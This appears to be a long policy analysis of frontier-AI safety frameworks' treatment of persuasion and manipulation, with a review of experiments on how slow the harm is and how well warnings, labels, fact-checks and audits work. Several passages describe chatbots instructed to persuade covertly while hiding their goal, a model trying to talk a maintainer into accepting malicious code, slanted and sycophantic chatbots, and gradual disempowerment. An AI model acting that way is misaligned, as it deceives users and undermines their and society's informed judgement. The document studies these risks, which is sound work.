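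Shyam Krishna, who leads research on AI policy at RAND Europe, was milder. He said OpenAI had changed its approach and might now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or for its ordinary usage rules. He added that it remained to be seen how this would work in politics, because AI's persuasive abilities were "still a contested issue". He made these comments in April 2025, before most of the large experiments.

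The best reply came from an AI safety researcher outside OpenAI who spoke anonymously to Goldman and Kahn. The researcher thought it reasonable to deal with malicious persuasion through terms of service, because the risk is hard to evaluate before release and less clear-cut than help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. The experiments support both points. The same skill has good and bad uses, so a company can't remove the harmful ones without weakening the useful ones. Much of the danger also depends on who uses a model and how many people they reach, which a company can't see until the model is in use.

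This is a good argument for relying on monitoring, but a weaker one for giving up tests. Monitoring shows what users are doing with a model that is already public, so a company can't use it to learn before release that a new model is far more persuasive than the last one. It also can't stop the company from slanting its own chatbot. A rough test, repeated on each new model, could at least reveal a sudden jump in persuasiveness.

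Outside researchers can do some of this testing, and the UK AI Security Institute has supported several of the largest experiments. But these researchers mostly test models that the public can already use, so their results usually come after release.

### Google DeepMind's two reasons

Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in version 3.0, in September 2025, and kept it in version 3.1, in April 2026, still marked as exploratory. The company says it does not demand more because of the "lower velocity of harm scenarios", meaning that damage would follow misuse more slowly than with other capabilities, and the "viability of social defenses" against large-scale misuse.

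Both are reasons only against protecting the model's weights through what Google describes as "security mitigations with substantial costs to innovation". They don't excuse the company from guarding against misuse of a model it releases.

If a model reached the critical level for manipulation, Google would have to develop safeguards against misuse before releasing it. Google would then test the safeguards and write a safety case, a structured argument that they have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. A governance body inside the company would have to approve the safety case. The procedure is the same for biological weapons and cyberattacks. Neither Gemini 3 Pro nor Gemini 3.1 Pro reached even the alert threshold for manipulation, so neither triggered this procedure.

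For security, Google uses a scale from RAND, a research organisation, on which higher levels protect against more capable attackers.

| Critical capability | Version 3.0 | Version 3.1 | Google's main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks | 2 | 2+ | Some of these threats are hard to defend against, but the people the model would help most are unlikely to be able to steal it |
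| Help with cyberattacks | 2 | 2+ | Governments might want the model, but automated defences and social adaptation could limit the damage |
| Harmful manipulation | 2 | 2+ | Harm is slower, and social defences are viable |
| Speeding up AI research substantially | 3 | 3 | A thief could advance to more powerful models, though the weights alone are only part of what is needed |
| Automating AI research fully | 4 | 4 | A thief with enough computing power could soon have far more powerful models |

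Google therefore asks for the same level of security for models capable of manipulation as for those that could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. It asks for more only for models that can do AI research. Speed matters most for these models, because Google fears that a thief could use one to reach dangerous capabilities before anyone had time to respond.

Version 3.1 raised the security level for all three kinds of misuse from 2 to 2+. The additions protect against insiders and well-resourced groups other than governments, and might include background checks, dedicated teams for insider threats and round-the-clock incident response. Google gave the same two reasons for the manipulation level, almost word for word, at both 2 and 2+, so they explain why it doesn't go higher, but not how it chose the level.

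They also leave out who would steal the model, which Google does consider for the other kinds of misuse. A government that runs influence operations is an obvious suspect, and level 2+ does not aim to stop governments. But such a government might gain little from the theft, because it can already download open models, and Hackenburg and colleagues made a small one about as persuasive as an older version of GPT-4o. Google allows for lower security when a model's abilities don't differ meaningfully from those of less protected public models. This may be a better argument for modest security than either of Google's two, as long as no company develops a model far more manipulative than the public ones.

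### What Google's framework leaves out

Version 3.1 also introduced a lower set of thresholds, called tracked capability levels, for harm that is significant but not severe. These cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and models that might evade human oversight, but not manipulation or cyberattacks. Suppose a new model made romance scams much more effective, ruining thousands of people without causing harm on the scale Google calls severe. It would not trigger any special measures under this framework, although Google's ordinary rules against fraud would still apply.

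Google's misuse rules cover people who exploit a released or stolen model. Google also considers insiders, and concludes that background checks and access restrictions are enough for now. Those controls might stop an employee from secretly changing a chatbot's instructions, as someone did at xAI, but they would not stop Google's leaders from deciding to slant the chatbot.

*AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, the Future of Life Institute's company-by-company assessment (2026), credits Google DeepMind for adding manipulation to its framework. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the research organisation GovAI, welcomes the higher security level but finds that Google could better justify its choice of thresholds. It also criticises the company for relying on its own judgement with little outside accountability. This is a particular problem for manipulation,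 because Google gives its two reasons in one sentence and cites no evidence for either.

### Other developers

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research, but not for persuasion. It has none for cyberattacks either, so the omission doesn't show that Anthropic considers manipulation less serious than everything else it studies. Manipulation does appear in the policy as something a model might do on its own initiative, and Anthropic recommends that developers of powerful, widely trusted systems look for evidence that their models have no tendency to deceive, manipulate or sabotage users.

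Other developers also disagreed in 2025. Meta's framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and OpenAI says its own five criteria draw partly on it. xAI's framework focused on malicious use and loss of control. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, published a framework that went further than any of these on persuasion. It set red lines, meaning outcomes that developers must not allow, for dangers that included large-scale persuasion and harmful manipulation.

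### Manipulation returns in legal documents

OpenAI excludes persuasion from one safety framework, but in May 2026 it published a second, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its obligations under California's law on advanced AI and the European Union's code of practice. Harmful manipulation is one of the second framework's four risk categories, alongside cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The category covers influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion or undermine democracy.

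The new document also sets a much lower threshold for serious harm. It covers the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The Preparedness Framework requires thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Persuasion can therefore fall outside the Preparedness Framework but inside the new document without any change in how dangerous OpenAI thinks it is. OpenAI (2026) still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

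Anthropic has separated its voluntary and legal commitments in a similar way. When it announced its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, it did not list manipulation among the risks. By July 2026, it was describing the framework as covering harmful manipulation too. Google has kept both kinds of commitment in one framework, which makes its treatment of manipulation look more different from its rivals' than it is.

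The legal documents don't treat manipulation the same way as other dangers. OpenAI sets out three tiers of capability for each of the other three categories and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It sets no tiers for manipulation, calls its approach exploratory, and says that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. OpenAI has thus accepted manipulation as a risk it must manage, but has not said how manipulative a model would have to be before the company held back its release.

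## Is the harm from manipulation in fact slow?

Google DeepMind cites the "lower velocity" of the harm as a reason for lighter security but doesn't set out the reasoning behind it. The argument could run like this:

1. Changing the beliefs of large numbers of people takes time.
2. People can notice a slow change while it is happening.
3. Once they notice it, they can answer it before the damage becomes permanent.
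4. Developers therefore have less reason to adopt costly restrictions in advance.

Google's argument requires only that manipulation cause harm more slowly than other dangerous capabilities do. Someone who stole a model that was good at hacking might use it the same night, while a propagandist with a stolen model would still have to persuade people. A few cases of fast manipulation wouldn't refute the argument unless they could also cause severe harm.

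The argument holds only if detecting the harm and responding to it together take less time than the harm takes to become irreversible. Suppose a company starts slanting its chatbot's answers eight weeks before an election. If outsiders find the slant after three weeks and need two more to get it removed and warn users, voters still have three weeks to reconsider. If outsiders need seven weeks to find it, the warning comes a week after the vote, even though the chatbot changes opinions no faster than in the first case.

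A fast change can also meet the condition if people react even faster. Grok suddenly began making claims about South Africa, but users noticed at once and the claims stopped within about a day.

OpenAI's criteria cover harms that no feasible measure could repair as well as harms that people feel immediately, so a slow harm can qualify. The criteria may change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026 after its Astra model came close to a critical threshold for cyberattacks.

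### How small weekly pushes add up

In a simple model that extends the earlier example of monthly conversations, a chatbot shifts average opinion by an amount *s* each week, and a fraction *d* of the accumulated shift fades each week. The total shift levels off at *s/d*, where the amount that fades each week equals the amount added.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the push is 0.01 standard deviations a week and 10% of the accumulated shift fades each week. The accumulated shift then levels off at 0.01 divided by 0.10, or 0.1 standard deviations.

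| Time | Total shift if 10% fades each week (SD) | Total shift if nothing fades (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| 8 weeks | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| 26 weeks | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| 52 weeks | 0.10 | 0.52 |

On a 0–100 scale with a standard deviation of 30 points, the shift after a year is 3 points in one case and almost 16 in the other. After two months the two cases still look much alike, so a short experiment may not distinguish them.

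Velez and colleagues found a shift of 0.034 standard deviations after eight weeks of covert persuasion. If 10% of the accumulated effect faded each week, the campaign would have added about 0.006 standard deviations a week, and the total shift would level off at about 0.06 if it continued. If none of the effect faded, the shift would reach about 0.22 after a year. Both projections are rough because the measured effect was barely distinguishable from zero and the weekly estimates did not clearly rise.

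A ceiling limits how far opinion shifts, but while the persuasion continues, opinion stays 0.1 standard deviations from where it would otherwise have been. If the persuasion stops, half of the shift disappears in about seven weeks.

The ceiling also holds only if the effect of every push eventually fades completely. If 14% of each effect were permanent, in line with the share that remained in the longest follow-up of policy opinions, the total would be about 0.16 standard deviations after one year and 0.8 after ten. A small permanent effect would therefore matter little in a single election campaign but a great deal over a decade.

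The push might also change as opinion moves. People who have come to agree with a chatbot may trust it more, which would make its next argument more effective. If this adds 5% of the accumulated shift each week, it cancels half of the fading and the ceiling doubles to 0.2. If it adds 10% or more, there is no ceiling. A growing shift might instead provoke resistance. If resistance removes another 10% of the shift each week, the ceiling falls to 0.05.

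Much of the disagreement over whether the harm is slow depends on whether influence strengthens itself or provokes resistance. An AI can sustain its influence, even if no single conversation changes anyone's mind permanently, by convincing people that it is their most reliable source of advice, so that they come back before the effect wears off.

### Would anyone notice?

Opinion polls, an obvious way to look for a slow change, are not very sensitive. Two polls of 1,000 people each would have to differ by about 0.09 standard deviations before chance became an unlikely explanation. In the model, a shift that large takes nine weeks if none of the effect fades and about 20 weeks if 10% fades each week.

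If the weekly push were half as strong and 10% faded each week, the total would level off at 0.05, and two such polls would probably never detect it. So fading limits the harm but also makes it harder to detect. Larger polls could detect smaller shifts, but they wouldn't show whether a chatbot, a recession or a scandal had caused them.

Investigators can instead look for the people behind a campaign. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts based in Israel. Investigators started from AI-generated social media posts and found a website with copied and misattributed academic work and an index of national "sovereignty" that favoured Russia. The operators had tried to hide their Russian origins. When OpenAI closed the accounts, the campaign seemed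 to have reached only relatively small audiences.

This case supports the claim that people can notice slow manipulation in time. But OpenAI could investigate partly because the operators were using its own service. Google's argument is about stolen model weights, and Google couldn't monitor a stolen model. The argument therefore relies on early detection when the developer has lost its best way to detect manipulation.

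Other people might still spot manipulation that uses fake accounts and websites. These have to be public to reach an audience, so journalists, platforms and rival campaigns can examine them. A private conversation leaves much less for outsiders to find, especially when each user sees different messages.

Noticing the harm also helps only if someone can respond to it. Costello and colleagues could correct false beliefs, but they knew whom the model had misled and how. If a model's weights were stolen, nobody could recall them or correct the model's behaviour, so any response would have to target the thief or the audience.

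### Cases where the harm is fast

Even if opinions soon revert, a shift before an election needs to last only until people vote. The fake audio clip in Slovakia appeared two days before the vote. A chatbot could sway voters even later, since many people ask about candidates on election day. If a company slanted its chatbot's answers that morning and the slant lasted about a day, as Grok's claims did, the polls would close before it ended.

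Fraud doesn't require a lasting change of mind either. In the donation experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, people gave money at the end of a single conversation, and a fraudster could ask for it just as quickly. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) concluded from a randomised experiment with 233 participants that people were susceptible to manipulation in both financial decisions, such as what to buy, and emotional ones, such as how to resolve a conflict.

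Mass persuasion can do harm quickly if it sets off a panic, such as a bank run. Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, describes this classic example in *Why do we need social singularity?* Customers hear that their bank is about to fail and rush to withdraw their money, and the withdrawals make a sound bank fail. Proving the rumour false the next day would not reverse the failure. Customers don't have to believe the rumour, because those who doubt it may still withdraw their money if they expect others to do so. Jedlička uses the example to explain how a belief can make itself true, not to predict what AI will do.

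Sometimes a manipulator needs to persuade only one person. In the test described by the UK AI Security Institute, a model tried to get a software maintainer to accept malicious code, and one decision by the maintainer would have been enough. The institute also cites reports that state-linked groups have used AI to build false identities and get hired as IT workers in Western companies. An impostor has to deceive the company only during hiring to gain access to its systems.

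Manipulation can also be the first step in a faster attack. If a model persuaded an employee to hand over a password, the damage would spread as fast as in other cyberattacks. Judging manipulation only by how quickly it changes public opinion would miss such attacks.

A single conversation may be enough to harm a person in crisis. Someone who is suicidal could come to serious harm before anyone else knows the conversation took place. Rival messages and public debate don't help in that situation, however well they work during an election campaign.

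Not all of these cases reach the scale of harm that Google calls severe. Frauds and harm to people in crisis would reach it only in large numbers, and each case would make it more likely that someone noticed the pattern. The slow-harm argument therefore still has some force for the total harm, although a later response would not undo the harm to earlier victims. The argument is weaker for elections, panics and the manipulation of people with critical access, because one event could do severe damage before a pattern emerged.

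### Slow harm that nobody stops

The opposite objection is that slow harm can be worse than fast harm, because no single step is alarming enough to make people act. A bank run forces a government to respond the same day. If people's trust in independent sources fell slightly each year, a response might never seem urgent.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, makes a broader version of this argument. Kasirzadeh contrasts a single decisive catastrophe with many smaller harms that build up until they pass a critical threshold. According to Jedlička, the paper's main scenario combines manipulation with surveillance, economic disruption and security threats, which together weaken society until it collapses. Manipulation could contribute to the disaster, without being its only cause, by making people less able to deal with the other problems.

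In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) ask whether people would notice such a process and coordinate to stop it, and answer "Not necessarily". Their subject is much wider than manipulation. They argue that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and government as AI takes over the work that makes these systems depend on people. But several of their reasons for doubt also apply to manipulation.

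Societies need time to learn about new dangers. Kulveit and colleagues point out that people only slowly became aware of the risks of spam, online radicalisation and social media addiction. They call this learned resistance cultural "antibodies". If AI can create and test new forms of persuasion faster than people learn to recognise them, what people learn may already be out of date.

Their other concern is that the institutions that should respond may be under the same influence. A government can regulate companies, but companies can use money to shape both government policy and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry, which did this for decades. Critics noticed that slow campaign long before it ended, but noticing it wasn't enough to stop it quickly. This is evidence against assuming that a harm will be answered in time once it is detected.

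A response can also create a new problem. If a government protected people from slanted chatbots by deciding what chatbots may say about politics, companies would be less able to manipulate citizens, but the government would be more able to. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden from one system to another.

Unlike most dangers, manipulation can make its victims less willing to fight it. People who have learned to trust a slanted chatbot may dismiss the journalists who expose it, or ask the chatbot whether the journalists are right. If enough people rely on the same few systems to judge what is true, whoever controls them could also influence the debate about whether the systems are safe. Manipulation would then lengthen both the time to detect the harm and the time to respond to it.

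In its framework, Google supports stricter security for models that speed up AI research, partly because a theft could have lasting effects on "society's ability to adapt to and govern powerful AI models". Large-scale manipulation could damage the same ability, but Google doesn't mention this when it discusses manipulation.

The argument from gradual harm has a serious weakness, however. If society could drift without noticing, the absence of visible drift is consistent with both gradual harm and no harm. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that measurement is difficult because there is often no external reference point. They suggest tracking, among other things, how much widely read or watched content humans still make and how common close relationships with AI have become. These measures could give early warning of growing dependence, but would not show that anyone was exploiting it.

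### Reasons to expect resistance

Jedlička criticises both of these accounts for including only feedback that makes the risks worse. But people also interpret what is happening to them, organise against it, and sometimes do the opposite of what they are pressed to do, a reaction psychologists call reactance. In the model, this resistance would lower the ceiling as the influence grew.

His examples include the Luddites, who smashed textile machinery in 1811 and 1812; the 2023 American screenwriters' strike, which sought rules on the use of AI; and recent hunger strikes against AI development. He adds that the workers AI threatens are often skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than those who lost their jobs to earlier machines.

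The examples are better evidence that people resist than that their resistance succeeds. Jedlička notes that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived. The people in these examples also knew what they were resisting. A weaver could see the power loom, and a screenwriter can read a contract that allows a studio to use AI. But someone whose chatbot slightly favours one policy may not notice anything to resist.

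Some people may also defend the systems that influence them. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists" whose jobs or profits depend on AI, and suggests that emotional bonds with AI could strengthen its position in society. Trials of repeated use have found that people can grow more attached to a chatbot even while enjoying it less.

Competition between persuaders is another source of resistance. If two sides push opinion equally hard in opposite directions, their effects roughly cancel out, even if each would be strong alone. This is a good reason to doubt that AI will give one party a permanent electoral advantage when both can use it. Competition offers less protection when the people who control the main chatbots want the same thing. Kulveit and colleagues observe that AI companies have an incentive to oppose some kinds of AI regulation. On that issue, switching to a competitor's chatbot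 might not provide an opposing view.

Differences between countries may help too. Jedlička expects AI to spread at different speeds under different laws and political systems, so a change in one country might not happen everywhere. Researchers could then compare places where a chatbot is widely used with places where it isn't. The comparison would not prove what caused a difference in opinion, but it would provide some of the reference points that Kulveit and colleagues say are missing.

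Past fears about persuasion are another reason for caution. Newspapers reported a mass panic after Orson Welles's 1938 radio drama about a Martian invasion, but historians have found little evidence of one. MKUltra, the CIA's secret programme of mind-control experiments, produced no reliable way to control people. More recently, many people have blamed social media for making politics more polarised, but the research is mixed.

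One explanation is that people are naturally wary of strangers who want something from them. A species whose members could easily be talked into acting against their own interests would not have done well. A short message from an unknown source is therefore unlikely to control most people, whether a human or a model wrote it.

But wariness protects people less from a source they already trust. A chatbot that has given someone good advice about their work and health for years is more like a friend or a spouse than a radio broadcast, and its owner can change what it recommends at any time. The eight-week experiment found no sign of influence building up, but its participants had used the chatbot for only a month when the covert persuasion began. We don't yet know whether people would be as hard to influence after several years.

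## What can social defences do?

Google DeepMind's second reason for lighter security is that society has workable defences against large-scale manipulation. Possible defences can act when a persuader delivers a message, when the other person decides whether to believe it, or when they decide whether to act on it. If people notice the attempt to persuade them before they believe the message, they may be harder to convince.

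| Step | What a defence can do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | Keep the message from reaching people | Account closures, audits that get a slanted chatbot fixed |
| Noticing | Show people who or what is trying to persuade them | Warnings, AI literacy lessons, inoculation, labels, provenance records |
| Believing | Give people reasons to doubt the message | Rival arguments, corrections, fact-checks, crowd-written notes |
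| Acting | Let people reconsider a decision | Telling buyers afterwards which products a seller promoted |

### Warnings and lessons

A few sentences of warning can weaken political persuasion by AI. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Some participants first read that chatbots can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be instructed to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue. Everyone then talked to a model that tried to change their view. The model was GPT-4.1 on housing policy in the first experiment and Grok 4.5 on one of 15 political questions in the second.

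Orchinik and Rand estimate that the warnings cut the shift in opinion by 48%, with a plausible range of 37% to 60%. Telling people which side the model would take worked no better than the general warning. People's trust in AI fell by less than 1 point out of 100, which could be due to chance.

The figure of 48% is less certain than its range suggests. When the researchers averaged the results in points instead of percentages, warnings reduced the average shift in opinion by about 2 points, or roughly a quarter of the 8.4-point shift without a warning. The two averages differ because the model was much more persuasive on some issues than on others, and each method weights those issues differently.

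Participants also read the warning immediately before the conversation. Someone who uses a chatbot every day might see such a notice once and forget it, and the experiments don't show whether the warning would still work a month later.

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested a longer lesson, in which participants acted as a language model in training. They predicted the next word, imitated sample answers and chose the replies people would prefer. Some exercises dealt with persuasion, including how a model can use emotion and personal details. A control group watched a video on the history of AI. Each participant then talked to a chatbot that asked for a charity donation, asked for money without naming a specific cause, or recommended a hotel.

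The lesson reduced the odds of being persuaded by 42%. If half the participants would have been persuaded without the lesson, about 37% would be after it. But the experiment had only 274 participants, and the true reduction could plausibly be anything from 4% to 65%. The lesson also seemed to make people less likely to give to charity, although those who did give offered more. It may therefore have made people warier of good requests as well as bad ones.

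Parts of this lesson resemble inoculation, which exposes people to a weakened form of a misleading technique so that they will recognise it later. According to Fan and colleagues, earlier inoculation games helped people to identify manipulative techniques but focused on the content of messages and not on AI as their source. That could be a serious limitation. People who have learned to spot scaremongering may recognise it in a chatbot too, but models are usually most persuasive about politics when they concentrate on facts, and a one-sided list of true statements contains no manipulative technique for them to spot.

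### Warnings that protect mistakes

A warning can also make people keep a false belief. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) studied 2,144 Americans who held a view that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT was told to remain truthful and argued for the economists' view.

Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. The strongest version of this message also showed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, with a politician from that party. Among participants who saw no message, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a 0–4 scale, and 34% abandoned it completely. Among those who saw the strongest message, agreement fell by 0.86 points, or 28% less, and 22% abandoned the misconception completely.

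People who saw the strongest message stayed interested in the conversation, writing more and arguing harder. Afterwards, they trusted AI chatbots slightly less and were less willing to use AI to challenge their opinions again.

DiGiuseppe and Robison told Democrats and Republicans opposite things about the same model's bias, and found no clear difference in how well the message worked on each party. Accusations of bias can therefore work whether or not they are true, and a politician could use them to keep supporters from believing an accurate chatbot. Other suspicions may matter less. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) found that labelling a model as Chinese had no significant effect on how much it changed Americans' attitudes, perhaps because they are less hostile to a Chinese model than to one linked to the opposing party.

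A neutral warning may do less to weaken the effect of true information. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues told some participants beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds about a conspiracy theory. The AI was still about as persuasive as it was without the warning, and presenting the conversation as a debate made no clear difference either. The study was designed to detect a halving of the effect, so it could have missed a smaller reduction. The result fits the idea that people who expect an argument still respond to good evidence, as long as they don't see its source as a political enemy.

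Warnings have had less effect when a chatbot gives advice or helps with writing. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a test, with 2,610 participants, of banners shown above a conversation with an overly agreeable chatbot. The more explicit banners made the chatbot seem less objective, but had limited effect on whether its advice influenced people. People also felt just as understood by it. The Star's *AI can sway your opinion, even when you know it's biased* (2026) describes an experiment in which about 2,500 people consulted a biased AI while writing about topics such as the death penalty and fracking. They largely moved towards its position even when the researchers had warned them.

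One reason may be that knowing about a bias doesn't tell people how to correct for it. A user who learns that a chatbot favours fracking still doesn't know which studies it left out, or what a balanced answer would have been.

### Labels and disclosure

An "AI-generated" label gives people even less information. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o about one of four policies, such as paying salaries to college athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author.

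The messages moved opinion by 9.7 points on average. About 95% of the people who saw the AI label believed it, but the messages persuaded them about as much as they persuaded people who saw no label. The measured difference was 0.1 points, and the true difference is unlikely to be more than 2 points in either direction. The label also didn't clearly affect how accurate people thought the message was, or whether they would share it.

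Gallegos and colleagues chose issues on which few people have firm views, so that the messages would be persuasive enough for a label to make a difference. They suggest that factual, logical writing may be convincing whoever wrote it, and that people might react differently to AI-written personal stories. In a similar test with conversations, *AI reduces conspiracy beliefs even when presented as a human expert* found that a model reduced unfounded beliefs equally well whether the researchers described it as an AI or as a human expert.

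People talking to a chatbot usually know that it is an AI, even without a label. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* reports an experiment in which 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. In every group, including the one that saw no label, at least 98% of participants knew they had talked to an AI. The chatbot moved opinion by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent EU-style label.

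Telling people what the chatbot was trying to do had a much larger effect. A third group saw the same label and the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for, its method, and the order to hide its goal. Opinion in this group moved by only 6.3 points. People argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative, but they didn't leave early. The experiment can't show which part of the disclosure mattered most. Learning that the chatbot had been told to hide its goal may have alarmed people more than learning that it had a goal.

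Such a disclosure depends on the persuader being honest. A fraudster would not show victims the chatbot's instructions. A campaign also has a reason to withhold them, because participants who saw the instructions found its methods less acceptable and supported harsher penalties for it.

Disclosure had little effect in a shopping experiment. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book to keep. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing at random would have picked a sponsored one about 20% of the time. Each person's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that really were, or zero if they noticed no bias. The table shows the average score.

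| How participants chose a book | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

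The drop after the warning and labels could be due to chance. The result may differ from politics because a sponsored book can still be good, so learning about the sponsorship gives a reader little reason to reject it. A voter who learns that a chatbot is arguing for one side has a clearer reason to suspect that it has left something out.

The experiment also tested whether disclosure would lead people to reverse a decision. Participants could swap their book for $1, and about a third kept the book. Salvi and colleagues then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the choice again. In the groups where the chatbot had promoted books, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points, or roughly one in seven of the original keepers. Disclosure after a decision may therefore change few people's minds, at least when the stakes are this low.

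### Rival persuasion

Opponents can answer a persuader without the persuader's cooperation. The large experiments on political persuasion didn't test whether the effects of opposing persuaders cancel out, because each participant talked to a persuader for only one side.

The closest evidence comes from the conspiracy experiments, in which Costello and colleagues followed the misleading conversation with a correction that more than reversed its effect. But the correcting model had the advantage of going last, and the facts supported its case. Neither side can count on such factual support in a debate about taxes.

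When both sides have reasonable arguments, the simplest assumption is that the smaller effect subtracts from the larger. If opposing campaigns used the strongest and weakest models from the second experiment by Chen and colleagues on the same voters, the side with the stronger model would come out about 7 percentage points ahead. A side that relied on human persuaders would also be at a disadvantage, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI beat even elite debaters. These estimates could be too high or too low, because people who hear both sides might become sceptical of both or stick with whichever argument they heard first.

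The number of people a chatbot reaches can matter far more than how persuasive its model is. Suppose a company uses its chatbot to argue for a policy, reaches 60% of its users and shifts their opinion by 5 points. A rival campaign has an equally persuasive chatbot but has to text people, and only 1.7% reply, as happened in one campaign in 2026. The company shifts average opinion by 3 points, and the campaign shifts it back by less than 0.1. Even a chatbot ten times as persuasive would reverse less than a third of the company's effect.

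Rival persuasion therefore works best as a defence when both sides have similar access to the audience, as two large parties often do. It works badly against the owner of a popular chatbot. Opponents also need to know what people have heard so that they can answer it.

### AI as a corrector

The same persuasive ability can help people give up false beliefs. Across the 2024 experiments by Costello and colleagues, conversations with GPT-4 Turbo reduced belief by about 20% among 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims true and none false, according to Scimex's *Using chatbots to reduce conspiracy beliefs*.

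This result was unusually strong. *The effectiveness of interventions addressing conspiracy beliefs*, a meta-analysis of 56 samples with 27,996 people, found that attempts to reduce such beliefs had a small effect on average.

More recent evidence suggests a smaller but still substantial benefit from AI conversations. By November 2026, a continuing review by Tappin, Hewitt and Hackenburg, cited by Velez and colleagues, put the average reduction in belief at 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials, compared with 0.79 and 1.15 in the original experiments. Part of the difference may come from how the effects were calculated. People who all believe a theory give similar ratings, so the standard deviation among them is small, and dividing by it makes an effect look larger.

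The conversations seem to work mainly by supplying relevant evidence, and Costello and colleagues suggest that humans might be about as effective if they had comparable evidence. For example, a doctor could ask a model for facts that address a patient's particular worry about a vaccine, then discuss them with the patient in person.

Reaching believers is harder. Participants in these experiments agreed to take part for pay and described their belief and reasons before the model replied. Outside a study, someone confident that the moon landing was faked has little reason to ask a chatbot to prove otherwise. A correction also requires a claim that evidence can settle, so it is less useful against a one-sided case for a debatable policy.

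People may not be able to tell an honest corrector from a dishonest one either. In the first of the experiments in which a model argued for or against a conspiracy theory, people rated the strength of the arguments for the theory at 4.1 out of 5 and those against it at 3.8. They also said the model arguing for the theory gave them more new information. Their trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, but slightly more after the misleading one. Someone who picks a chatbot because it seems informative and pleasant could easily pick a misleading one.

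### Fact-checks, notes, provenance and takedowns

Fact-checkers influence beliefs by telling people that a claim is false. Conversations with models contain far more claims than human fact-checkers could handle. In the conspiracy experiments, a typical conversation contained 35 claims, of which about 12 were specific, checkable and directly relevant to the theory. But AI can check claims too. Costello and colleagues used a model with web search to rate 95,707 claims from three experiments. They could do this because they had every transcript.

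Even perfect fact-checking would miss a misleading selection of true statements. Fact-checking should help more against conspiracy theories, which rely more on false claims, than in ordinary political debates.

Crowd-written notes spread the work among volunteers. On X, for instance, users can propose a note that adds context to a post, and the platform displays it only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful. This makes it harder for one side to use notes to attack the other. But agreement takes time, and on the most divisive subjects it may never come. The system also depends on many people seeing the same post, so it works much better for a viral video than for advice that a chatbot gives to one person.

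Provenance records are meant to help people notice AI-generated or altered content. Standards such as C2PA attach information about a file's origin and later edits to the file. These records could help against a fake recording, like the audio clip that spread before the Slovak election, because it works only if people think it is real. They would do little against a persuasive argument, since people who know that AI wrote an argument find it just as convincing. A missing record also doesn't show whether a file is genuine, because many genuine files have none and a screenshot may not keep the original's record.

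Platforms and AI companies can close the accounts behind an influence operation to disrupt the delivery of its messages. This can protect people who would never read a warning or a fact-check. The evidence comes mostly from company reports, which list the closed accounts and sometimes estimate their audiences. These reports don't show how many people would have changed their minds if the accounts had stayed open, and many of the operations had small audiences. Operators can open new accounts or switch to a model they run themselves, and a company is unlikely to act against its own chatbot.

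### Outside audits of chatbots

Velez and colleagues propose audits for that last case but didn't test them. They point out that covert persuasion has to show up in what a chatbot writes, so outsiders could send it the same questions at regular intervals and check whether its answers become more political.

Their own experiment suggests how much work an audit would take. The chatbot with the hidden instruction mentioned a basic income in about 3.4% of conversations. If an auditor's questions had the same chance of producing a mention, the auditor would need about 87 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A single mention would prove little, since an ordinary chatbot can bring up the subject too, so the auditor would have to compare many answers with those of an earlier version or another chatbot. This is practical for one subject, and questions about jobs or automation would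 give quicker results, but the auditor has to know which subject to test.

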